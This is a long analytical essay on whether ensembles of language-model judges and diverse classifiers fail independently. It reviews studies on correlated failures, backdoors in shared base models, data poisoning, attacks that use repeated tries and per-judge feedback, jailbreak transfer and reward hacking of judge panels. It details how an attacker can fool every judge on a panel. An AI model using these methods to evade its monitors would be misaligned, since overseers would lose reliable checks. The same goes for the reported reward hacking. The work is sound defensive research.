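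Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish several reasons two defences might differ. Keeping development teams apart removes some common influences, but designers can expect independent failures at best. Even receiving the same inputs tends to make the two defences' failures positively correlated. Requiring the teams to use different methods makes negative correlation possible. A designer who knows the weaknesses of one defence can go further and choose another that is strong against the attacks most likely to get past the first. Buying judges from different companies mainly keeps the teams apart. It does not ensure that one judge covers for another unless the buyer checks what each one misses.

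The two judges that rank highest individually may therefore not make the best pair. In the example above, the judges can fail together on at most 2% of code and 2% of prose, whatever the correlation between them, because that is the better judge's failure rate on each. On the rare format the limit is 95%, so the pair may offer almost no protection there.

### Repeating the experiment with programs written by AI

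Language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, so researchers are again asking whether separately written programs fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running software. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 of these passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The failures came from a few recurring bugs, and many occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

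Voting still improved reliability considerably. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, whereas a majority vote of three failed on 131. About 68% of possible groups of three never failed. But random inputs rarely trigger bugs that need special conditions, so these results do not show how the same groups would perform against someone who knew about the recurring bugs.

A broader study, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers asked twelve models to solve them in five programming languages with three styles of prompt and discarded the programs that failed basic tests. To measure the value of voting, they calculated how much more reliable a group would be than its average member if its errors were independent. They then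 measured how much of that gain the group achieved. The results depended mainly on whether the programs came from different models:

| Programs in the vote | Share of the expected gain, all groups | Share when one model wrote every program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

Average reliability, the chance of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone, the best single model.

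About 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, compared with about 66% on ordinary tests. Part of this overlap may come from some tests being harder than others, because the comparison with chance assumes that all the tests within each group are equally hard. Even so, an attacker who prefers unusual inputs would probably find failures more correlated than they were on ordinary tests.

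Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. One problem was to determine whether values on a grid were connected, and 34 faulty programs for it showed 16 different patterns of failed tests. These different patterns hid a mistake that most of the programs shared. These programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

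Two judges might share a misunderstanding but fail on different benign items because it affects each one differently. Measures built on records of right and wrong answers, including phi, could then miss the shared misunderstanding. Someone who identified it could look for an input on which it misleads both judges. Nogueira and colleagues studied programs, not judges, and did not use the strongest available models, so their figures cannot be applied to a panel of current judges.

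### What language-model judges have in common

Judges have more in common than the programmers in the 1986 experiment did. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what AI systems that write, protect and test software can share, from their training data to the standard they check their work against. Ghanem offers this as a framework for measurement and does not show how much each shared factor contributes to joint failures.

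Most models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict text from a very large collection. Different developers use much of the same public text, so a misconception common in that text can reach all their models. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found security weaknesses in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same mistakes across the models. A judge that learned from the same insecure code may treat such code as normal and approve it.

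Judges may also inherit the same specific errors from another model. Two companies can start from the same base model, which is a pretrained model that others adapt for their own uses. A developer can also train a new model on the output of an existing one, a process called distillation. Suppose that one base model in five has a misconception that makes any judge built on it fail on input x, so that θ(x) is 0.2. Two judges built on separately chosen base models both fail on x with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they share a base model, the probability is 20%. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that the choice of one version doesn't affect the choice of the other, so it understates joint failures when judges share a base model.

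Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant by rewarding responses that people or other models prefer. If several developers reward a confident tone, for example, their judges may all give too much credit to a confident wrong answer. Judges may also share errors if developers train them on verdicts from the same AI labeller, since each judge can learn that labeller's mistakes.

Other common causes of failure lie outside the models. A developer usually gives every judge on a panel the same rubric, the written criteria for a good response. If the rubric doesn't prohibit something dangerous, every judge that follows the rubric correctly will approve responses that contain it, even if one of the judges is a model from another company. Ghanem makes the same point about software, where checks that compare a program with its specification cannot catch an error in the specification.

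Judges can also share evidence. Suppose a coding agent reports that its changes passed every test, and a panel must decide whether to approve the changes from that report alone. If the report is false, all the judges may approve, even if their reasoning is entirely different and their errors on other tasks are uncorrelated. An attacker who controls the report can therefore target the whole panel with one false claim.

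The strong correlations between developers that Kohli and Hossain and colleagues measured do not show which of these causes was responsible. Ghanem notes that organisations can license the same model and still meet an established standard for independent verification, which requires technical, managerial and financial independence. Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly for each pair of systems. One suggested test compares how often a checker misses flaws produced by a particular model with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. If it misses 30% of the model's flaws and 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the checker and the model share a weakness.

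Ghanem also recommends checks that work differently, such as programs that search code for known types of error, or mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification. These checks do not inherit misconceptions from training text, but they cover only the types of fault they were designed to find. They also cannot correct a specification that omits something important.

### Failures that someone has planted

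A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A judge with a backdoor might assess ordinary responses normally but approve any response that contains the trigger. Whoever plants the backdoor has a reason to preserve the judge's normal behaviour, because a drop in accuracy could alert the developer.

Benign data cannot reveal a backdoor that works as intended. If no benign item contains the trigger, the judge gives the same verdicts as it would without the backdoor, so its failure rate and its phi with every other judge are also the same. Collecting more benign data could eventually expose a natural blind spot, but not a backdoor whose trigger never appears in ordinary work.

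The effect on a panel depends on how many of its judges have the same backdoor. Suppose that three judges each approve 10% of bad responses and that their errors are otherwise independent. The table shows the chance that a bad response containing the trigger gets past the panel:

| Judges with the backdoor | All three must approve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 1% | 19% |
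| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

A backdoor in one judge weakens the panel, but the other two judges still reject most bad responses. If two of the three have the backdoor, a majority vote gives no protection. The phi measured on benign data is zero in every row.

Whether several judges could acquire the same backdoor depends partly on how easily someone can plant one. An attacker may be able to do so by poisoning training data, which means adding or altering material that a developer will train on. Ghanem describes research in which a handful of crafted files was enough to steer a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions. Other research that Ghanem cites found that poisoning the very large datasets that developers collect from the web is practical at modest cost. Neither finding shows how much poisoned data it would take to corrupt a judge.

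The most direct way to compromise several judges at once is through a base model they share. If that model has a backdoor, every judge built on it could inherit the backdoor unless later training removes it. Ghanem cites a preprint by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to insert exploitable bugs in response to a trigger still did so after safety training. Companies that separately adapt the same compromised base model therefore can't assume that their own training will remove the backdoor.

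Developers who share no model could also train on the same poisoned public source. For this to affect all their judges, each developer would have to collect the material and fail to filter it out, and its effect would have to survive the rest of training. Ghanem lists shared exposure to poisoned data among the risks of overlapping training text, but treats as a hypothesis the broader claim that systems with shared origins fail together when building, defending and testing software.

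To investigate the overlap, Ghanem suggests that developers disclose how much of their training data they have in common and that researchers plant harmless, recognisable markers in public sources. Finding the markers in models from several developers would show that one source can reach all of them, but not that a backdoor from that source would survive in their judges.

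## How a searching attacker changes the odds

A joint failure rate applies to a single try, but someone who wants a bad response approved will usually try more than once and may learn from each failure. Repeated tries and learning change the odds by very different amounts.

### Many tries

Suppose that all the judges on a panel fail together on 1 in 10,000 tries, and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.9999^n:

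| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99% |

At a cent per try, 10,000 tries would cost the attacker $100. But if the developer stops each person after 100 tries, each has only a 1% chance of succeeding, so a low joint failure rate helps a lot when the developer can also limit tries.

Correlation affects how many tries an attacker needs. Two judges that each fail on 1% of tries fail together on 1 in 10,000 if their errors are independent. If their errors have a correlation (phi) of 0.33, they fail together on about 1 in 300, so the attacker has a 63% chance of fooling both at least once within 300 tries instead of 10,000. A low phi gives this protection only if the attacker's inputs resemble the ones on which the evaluator measured it.

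The table also assumes that every target is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that 1% of targets have a joint failure rate of 1% per try and the rest never get through. The average is still 1 in 10,000. An attacker who wants one specific target has only a 1% chance, even after 10,000 tries, because that target is probably invulnerable. An attacker who doesn't mind which target gets through can spread the tries over 10,000 different targets and still has a 63% chance. An evaluator can distinguish this case from equal vulnerability only by trying many times on each target.

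An attacker can sometimes succeed by resubmitting the same input, because a language model can return different verdicts on the same text. If each of two judges approves a particular bad response 5% of the time, independently of the other judge and of earlier runs, then submitting it 1,000 times gives a 92% chance that both approve it on the same run at least once. A developer can prevent this by storing the first verdict and reusing it for identical text, but the attacker can get a new verdict by changing a word.

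### What the attacker learns from a failed try

So far the attacker has been guessing blindly. Suppose again that two judges each fail on 1% of random variations of a bad response, and that their failures are independent. The expected number of tries depends on what the attacker sees:

| What the attacker sees | Expected tries to fool both judges |
|---|---|
| Each judge's verdict | About 200, at best |
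| Only the panel's decision | 10,000 |
| Nothing | 10,000, without knowing which try succeeded |

An attacker who sees both verdicts can first find a change to the response that fools judge A, which takes about 100 tries, and then vary the rest of the response until it also fools judge B, which takes about 100 more. The tries add up to about 200 instead of multiplying. A third judge of the same kind raises the total to about 300, compared with a million for an attacker who sees only a unanimous panel's decision. These totals assume that whatever fooled A keeps working while the attacker changes other things. If the judges react to the same parts of the response, a change that fools B may undo the one that fooled A, and the attacker will need more tries.

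A panel that requires unanimous approval reveals little through its decisions, because a rejection looks the same whether one judge objected or all of them did. Developers can lose this advantage by returning the judges' reasons with each rejection. Numerical scores are even more useful to an attacker, because a rise from 3 to 6 shows that a change helped even though the panel still rejected the response.

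An attacker who sees nothing can keep submitting inputs if one approval at any time is enough. Otherwise, they can practise on other models and hope the result transfers, meaning that an input made to fool one judge also fools another that wasn't used to make it.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured how much repeated tries and feedback help. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders on 21 tasks, some of which resemble judging, such as reviewing code or assessing a supplier. The attacker wrote one part of the defender's input, saw the reply and whether the try had succeeded, and could try up to 15 times. The defender had no memory of earlier tries. Over 945 contests, the attackers' success rates were:

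| Defender | First try | Within 15 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract of Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range of success rates after 15 tries, 8.3% to 19.0%, and the same 0–1% on the first try. Success was still rising at the fifteenth try, so the final rates depend on the number of tries allowed as well as on the defenders.

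Repetition alone could explain much of the increase. If Gemini fell for 1% of independent tries, at least one of 15 tries would succeed 14% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. For the other two defenders, 315 contests without a first-try success do not rule out a rate of nearly 1%. A separate control on three tasks tested whether feedback mattered. Attackers that could see their earlier tries and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that also had 15 tries but could not see this history succeeded in none. In two of the 13 successes, the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but the difference remains large without them.

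Memory on the defender's side had the opposite effect. In another control, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests against a defender that started afresh each time, but in 17 of 54 against one that remembered the earlier tries. A panel that judges each submission in isolation therefore lacks a useful defence.

Jain and colleagues attacked single models, so their benchmark does not measure joint failure, but it contains some encouraging evidence for panels. In a larger follow-up with one attacker, Gemini wrongly accepted a research paper in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Claude in none. Claude was the weakest of the three on a secret-protection task, failing in 38 of 60. An attacker who has to fool all three judges must fool the most resistant one, so a unanimous panel would probably have stopped this attacker on the paper task. This inference depends on Claude's record under attack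 and could not have been drawn from a low phi on benign data.

That record covers one attacker, and others may find different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues pooled the successful inputs of all three attacking models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct ones as the best attacker found alone, using three times the budget. Human attackers might also try things that the attacking models refuse to do.

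### Two independent hash functions

Cryptography has a proven case where the amounts of work needed to defeat two independent defences add instead of multiplying. A hash function turns a message of any length into a fixed number of bits. A collision is a pair of different messages with the same output, and a good hash function makes collisions very hard to find. With a 160-bit output, an attacker who hashes random messages needs about 2^80 of them on average to find a collision.

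One way to get more security is to join the outputs of two such functions, F and G. The result has 320 bits, for which a random search would take about 2^160 messages. Cryptographers widely believed that this worked as long as the two functions were independent. Joux, in *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* (2004), showed that about 2^86 steps are enough if F is iterated. An iterated hash function processes a message in blocks and carries a short internal state, here 160 bits, from one block to the next. The argument has four steps:

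1. From F's initial state, find two different blocks that lead to the same next state. This takes about 2^80 steps.
2. Do the same from that new state, and continue until there are 80 pairs of blocks. The total is 80 × 2^80, or about 2^86.
3. Choose either block from each pair. There are 2^80 ways to do so, and they give 2^80 different messages with the same output under F.
4. Hash these messages with G. Since 2^80 messages are enough to expect a collision under G, two of them will probably agree there as well, and they already agree under F.

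The fourth step adds only about 2^80 to the total work. Joux's argument holds even if G is a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are completely random and so independent of F. Hidden correlation between the functions therefore cannot explain the result. The attack works because, once the attacker has found 80 collisions under F, they get an enormous number of further ones with no extra work and can search among them for a collision under G. Adding a third iterated function of the same size raises the work to around 2^95, compared with the 2^240 one would expect from the intuition about independence.

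A judge could have a similar weakness if one successful attack on it gave the attacker many more. Suppose that judge A, once persuaded, ignores most of the remaining text. The attacker can then rewrite that text until it fools judge B, so the effort needed to fool both judges is the sum of the effort for each. This works even if B's errors are independent of A's.

But Joux's result applies to a particular structure, which language-model judges may not have. Even among hash functions, Joux examined several published schemes that seemed vulnerable because they relied on joined outputs or related properties, and found an obstacle to the attack in each. *Design Principles for Iterated Hash Functions* (Lucks, 2004) then showed that an internal state larger than the output makes iterated functions measurably more secure against attacks of this kind. This remedy required changing how each function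 works, beyond making the functions independent of one another.

### Failed transfer and joint attack

Evaluators often test whether two judges share vulnerabilities by making inputs that fool judge A and trying them on judge B. Even if these inputs almost never fool B, an attacker who searches for an input that fools both judges at once can still succeed. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that the judges have separate weaknesses.

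If 1% of the inputs that fool judge A also fool judge B, and an attack on A finds one of A's failures at random, then only 1% of attacks transfer to B. An attacker who can test inputs on both judges needs about 100 successes against A to find one that works on both, and probably fewer if the search takes B into account from the start. A successful transfer proves that the judges share a blind spot, but a failed one doesn't rule it out.

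In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 publicly downloadable models that accept both images and text. They used full access to a model's internal workings to search for images that would make it comply with harmful requests. An image made for one model always worked on that model but on none of the others, even those that shared its language model or image-processing component.

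The researchers then made one image to attack eight models at once, and repeated this with three different sets of eight. Each image worked on all eight models it was made for and on none outside the set. Making it took about as many optimisation steps as an attack on a single model. An evaluator who measured only transfer between pairs of these models would have found almost none, even though an attacker with access to all eight could defeat them together with one image.

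Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that images may leave the attacker too much freedom. A 512 × 512 colour image can take roughly 10^2,000,000 different values, compared with about 10^100 for the short pieces of text used in earlier attacks on language models. With so many possible images, the attacker can easily find one that fools a given set of models, and that image need not exploit features that other models share. If they are right, fooling several models at once would be harder through text than through images. Most panels of judges read text, and the models in these experiments were answering users rather than judging, so the ease of fooling eight models at once may not carry over to panels.

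The researchers did get images to transfer between very similar models. Between models that began from the same starting point and differed only in some additional training data, a harmful-compliance score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model under attack. Images made for eight models closely related to a target worked on the target almost as well as a direct attack. The researchers also said they were not claiming that transferable attacks do not exist.

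Later work has found attacks that transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that text attacks can transfer between models from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues used, especially models built on the same family of language model. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports images that transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to attacks that fitted too closely to the model they were made for. A low transfer rate therefore partly reflects the attack methods available at the time of measurement.

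Transfer can also depend on direction. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests three times against each defender. The inputs succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally fooled and in 11.8% against the other two. The 67.2% is a better baseline for the 11.8% than 100% is, since even the original target did not fail every time. Inputs that had fooled GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but inputs that had fooled Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Phi is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this difference.

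Transfer is the right thing to measure for some attackers. If a panel combines a public model with a private one, an attacker may be able to practise only on the public model. A low transfer rate then offers protection as long as the attacker cannot query the private model or learn its verdicts from the panel's decisions.

### How far away the nearest failure is

A small failure rate might suggest that failures are far from ordinary inputs, so that an attacker would have to change an input a great deal to reach one. In at least one mathematical setting this is wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply a known theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, to the errors of image classifiers. Suppose that inputs are lists of numbers, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation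 σ, and that a classifier fails on a region with probability μ below one half. Then

median distance from an input to the nearest failure ≤ −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard normal curve with probability μ to its left. This holds for every possible classifier. If the failure region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, the median distance equals the limit, and no other shape can put the failures further away.

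The theorem makes no distinction between the failures of one judge and the joint failures of several, since it applies to any region. If judges each fail on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, the first three rows of this table correspond to one, two and three judges:

| Probability of the failure region | Half of all inputs lie within |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7σ |
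| 1 in a million | 4.8σ |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ |

Each extra judge makes joint failure 100 times rarer but increases the distance from a typical input to the nearest joint failure by only 1.0σ to 1.4σ. These distances are small when inputs contain many numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and two such inputs drawn at random are typically about 78σ apart. Half of all inputs would lie within 4.8σ of a one-in-a-million failure, which is about a sixteenth of the distance between two random inputs.

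Ford and colleagues added random noise to images and compared each classifier's error rate with the distance to the nearest error they could find. For all five classifiers, the distances were already close to the theoretical limit. Reducing errors in noise and moving errors further away were largely the same task.

The argument is only an analogy for text. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker cannot move a response by 4.8 standard deviations in a chosen direction, and ordinary responses do not follow a normal distribution. Ford and colleagues also assume that the right answer stays the same when the input changes, but changing a dangerous response can make it harmless, so the nearest input that a judge approves may be one it should approve. The theorem gives no limit if the judges never fail together, and it does not show how hard a nearby failure is to find. However, it establishes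 that, for at least one kind of data, a tiny failure rate does not imply a large distance to the nearest failure.

### Training as a search

A panel can face this kind of search without a human attacker. A model trained on the panel's scores tends to find whatever the panel wrongly rewards. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses so that the scores can serve as a reward. For each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, they built 25 reward models that differed only in the random choices made during training. Although all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, two models pretrained with different random choices disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 candidate responses was best, both on summarisation and on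 a task of helping a user.

Those differences made averaging useful. On the summarisation task, the researchers used the average score of five separately pretrained reward models to choose among candidate summaries. In 90% of cases, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting model's own, compared with 85.3% when the researchers used a single reward model to choose.

Averaging failed where all five reward models made the same mistake. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained to summarize accurately left out more of the numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the responses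 no longer resembled their training data.

The reward models also agreed less about how to rank summaries as training went on. An evaluator measuring correlation at the end would have found more diversity than at the start, even though training against any of the five models still produced longer summaries.

A theoretical analysis by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explains when correlation does limit this kind of search. They treat each judge's score as the response's true quality plus an error with variance σ². The error in the panel's average score then has variance v, which is σ² divided by the effective number of votes, with the correlation between the judges' score errors taking the place of phi. Suppose that someone generates K candidates and picks the one with the highest average score. If extreme errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution,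 and leaving aside any constant bias, the panel overstates the quality of the chosen response on average by at most

√(2v × ln K)

With 32 candidates, this limit is 2.6σ for one judge, 2.0σ for five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2σ for five judges with independent errors. With 1,000 candidates, the limit for the five correlated judges rises only to 2.9σ. Low correlation therefore reduces what an attacker can gain by choosing among ordinary candidates. This result depends on the errors behaving the same way throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab state that it does not cover full training, in which the model being trained can change until that condition fails.

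They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a response by two points, it gets the same scores as a response that really is two points better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence of quality, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

On 120 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each, picking by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct candidate. Picking by the best single judge gave a correct answer 7.5% of the time, a difference that could be chance, but averaging clearly reduced how much the judges overrated the chosen answers. The model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so results might differ with stronger models.

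Using judges from different developers has not removed the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a small model on the averaged verdicts of four evaluators from Alibaba, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. Its accuracy on school maths problems improved at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, which may have made the panel easier to exploit, but the other three stayed fixed.

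Shared errors can also make judges too strict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges doubt a particular kind of correct answer, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse questions of that kind even when it knows the answer. Only errors that followed a pattern spread this way. A panel that shares the doubt passes it on just as a single judge does.

Training does not find every weakness, however. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers trained models on maths problems with a single judge as the only source of reward. As a check on their method, they built one judge that accepted any answer that was not in the required format. A model primed to give such answers began to exploit this loophole after 150 training steps and about 300 wrongful approvals. A model that had not been primed gave only five such answers in 76,800 responses and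 never learned to exploit the judge. A loophole that a model almost never triggers can therefore survive training unnoticed, but a person who already knew about this one could have used it on the first try.

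## What happened to image classifiers trained to fail differently

Since at least 2017, researchers have been building sets of image classifiers that fail differently, explicitly to resist attack. Others then attacked many of these defences again, so there is evidence of how well the designers' claims held up.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still see the same object. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and ships. Each image has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each value by at most a fixed amount. Most people would not notice changes within a limit of 0.01. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the defence still labels correctly after the attack. An ensemble is a set of classifiers whose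 outputs the developer combines.

### Combining weak defences (2017)

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. They distinguished a static attacker, who does not know about the defence, from an adaptive one, who knows how it works and designs the attack for it. They tested three combinations of defences against an adaptive attacker.

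One defence ran a classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flagged the image if the answers differed too much. Its designers chose the two treatments to complement each other, because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Against static attackers, it correctly sorted 99.74% of a mixed set of normal and altered images. He et al. fooled it on every image they attacked. Compared with defeating colour reduction alone, this took alterations that were 23% larger on handwritten digits but smaller on CIFAR-10.

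Another combination used specialist classifiers, each trained on a subset of the classes, together with a general one. The attack by He and colleagues again succeeded on every image, with alterations 81% larger than a single classifier required. They also combined three detectors that different groups had designed, and rejected an image if any detector flagged it, just as a panel might require every judge to approve. The average alteration grew by about 60% but remained imperceptible.

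Every attack succeeded, so the useful comparison is how much the attacker had to alter the images, which shows how much harder each added detector made the attack. He et al. suggested that the added difficulty was so small because of transfer, meaning that images made to fool one detector can also fool another. This happened between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair of detectors and the direction of transfer. A joint attack on all three detectors succeeded despite the lower rates.

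### Two ways of building in diversity (2019)

Two groups then tried to train ensembles to be diverse, which goes further than choosing different defences and hoping that they complement each other.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) considered training networks to make different errors, the direct way to lower phi. They rejected this because modern networks label almost all their training images correctly, so pushing them to err differently would mostly make them less accurate. Instead, they trained the networks to spread probability differently over the wrong answers.

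Suppose that one network gives a photograph a 70% probability of showing a dog and 10% each to car, frog and ship. Another also gives 70% to dog but 10% each to plane, truck and cat. For two networks, the diversity measure takes three steps:

1. Remove the right class from each network's list of probabilities.
2. Treat each remaining list as a vector and scale it to length 1.
3. Find the cosine c of the angle between the two vectors. The diversity is 1 − c².

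The two networks in the example give probability to different wrong answers, so c is 0 and the diversity is 1, its maximum. If they had spread probability over the wrong answers identically, the diversity would be 0. For larger ensembles, the measure is the squared volume that the vectors span. Pang and colleagues reasoned that an alteration that pushes one network towards "car" would be less likely to mislead a network that favours other wrong answers. They also had to reward the ensemble for leaving some probability on wrong answers, because a network that gives all its probability to the right answer has none left to spread.

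On ordinary images, the method worked as intended. The three networks' average error rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's error fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%, so combining the networks corrected more of their individual mistakes than before. Pang and colleagues then tested the ensemble against an attacker who knew everything about the networks and could change each colour value by 0.01. They reported a robust accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 23.4% for an ensemble trained in the usual way.

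In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) defended against a weaker attacker, who knows the training data and the design of the networks but not their parameters. This attacker trains a substitute ensemble, makes images that fool it, and relies on those images transferring to the original ensemble.

The loss measures how wrong a network's answer is, and its gradient at any image is the direction of change to the image that raises the loss fastest. If two networks' gradients point the same way, an alteration that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore trained their networks to make the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients small. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

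With a perturbation limit of 0.03, the most successful attack left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% robust accuracy and the diverse one with 50.0%. With a limit of 0.09, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. On unaltered images, the diverse ensemble was 84.0% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary one.

### Attacks designed for each defence (2020)

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen defences they attacked, which came from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all of the original papers had already reported tests against adaptive attacks, yet most of the defences added no robustness.

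Three of the thirteen were ensembles, including the one from Pang and colleagues. In Verma and Swami's ensemble, each network learned to answer a different yes-or-no question about the classes, so that the pattern of answers identified the class even if some answers were wrong. Sen and colleagues took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision.

| What differed between the networks | Original robust accuracy | After the new attack | What had misled the original test |
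|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 48.4% (limit 0.01) | 0% (limit 0.01) | The attacks stopped too early |
| Questions learned | 57% (limit 0.031) | Under 5% (limit 0.031) | Numerical errors disrupted the attacker's search |
| Numerical precision | 13.5% (limit 0.1) | 1.5% (limit 0.031) | The tests included no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks |

The first row shows how much the robust accuracy measured for a single ensemble can depend on the attacker's computation. Pang and colleagues gave their main attacks ten small steps per image. With larger steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It was 20% with 50 steps and levelled off at 10% with 250. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%, and adding a different kind of search, repeated a few times, brought it to 0%.

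Pang and colleagues tested many attacks, but three of the main ones worked in nearly the same way, so if one fell short, the others probably would too. The number of attacks therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was. An evaluator choosing attacks to test a panel can overlook this kind of similarity as easily as a developer choosing the panel's members.

Verma and Swami's ensemble still had nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every colour value by 0.5. That is enough to turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier could do better than guess, which would be right about 10% of the time. The attack must have been failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. Verma and Swami had cited the same results as evidence that their defence was genuine, because accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger changes.

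Tramèr and colleagues concluded only that the original tests had not shown these techniques to work, not that the techniques are worthless. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all acknowledged that the attacks were effective except one group, which did not reply. Kariyappa and Qureshi's ensemble was not among the thirteen defences, and they made claims only about attackers who rely on transfer.

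### Why diverse gradients are not enough (2021)

*TRS* (2021), short for Transferability Reduced Smooth, found that gradients at right angles do not alone prevent attacks from transferring between networks, because a gradient describes the loss only near one point.

The boundaries between right and wrong answers can lie close together for two networks even if their gradients differ at nearly every point. The boundaries are roughly like two walls that both run north-east, each made of short segments that go alternately north and east. If one wall goes north wherever the other goes east, they are at right angles almost everywhere but never more than a step apart, so anyone who crosses one has almost crossed the other.

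This cannot happen if the gradients change slowly from one image to the next, a property called smoothness. The *TRS* researchers proved a limit on transfer for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong label:

transfer probability ≤ (sum of the two networks' average losses) / (m − εB × (1 + √((1 + c)/2)) − βε²)

Here ε is the size of the alteration, B is the greatest length of either gradient, c is the largest cosine between the gradients at any input, and m is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the attacker's chosen label on an unaltered image. Smoother networks have a smaller β, which is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. The limit applies only if the denominator is positive.

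This example uses invented values of 0.2 for the sum of the losses, 2 for m, 1 for B and 0.5 for ε. If the gradients never change (β = 0), the limit is 20% for identical gradients and 17% for gradients at right angles. If β is 4, the limit for gradients at right angles rises to 137%, which is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. Accuracy on ordinary images affects the limit through the numerator, but low losses on those images cannot make up for a denominator close to zero.

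One change to an image can defeat two networks even if both are perfectly smooth and their gradients are at right angles. Suppose that each network fails after a change of size 1 along its own gradient, and that each gradient is the same at every input. The smallest change that defeats both then has size √(2/(1 + c)), where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. At right angles this is 1.41, so adding a second network that is immune to transfer makes the attacker's change only 41% larger. The size grows without limit only as the gradients approach opposite directions. *TRS* deliberately avoids training for that, because the networks would contradict each other on the same image.

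Their training method penalises both aligned gradients and large gradients in the area around each training image. They compared the result with earlier ensembles, using attackers who knew everything about the networks:

| Training method | One-step attack, limit 0.02 | 50-step attack, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
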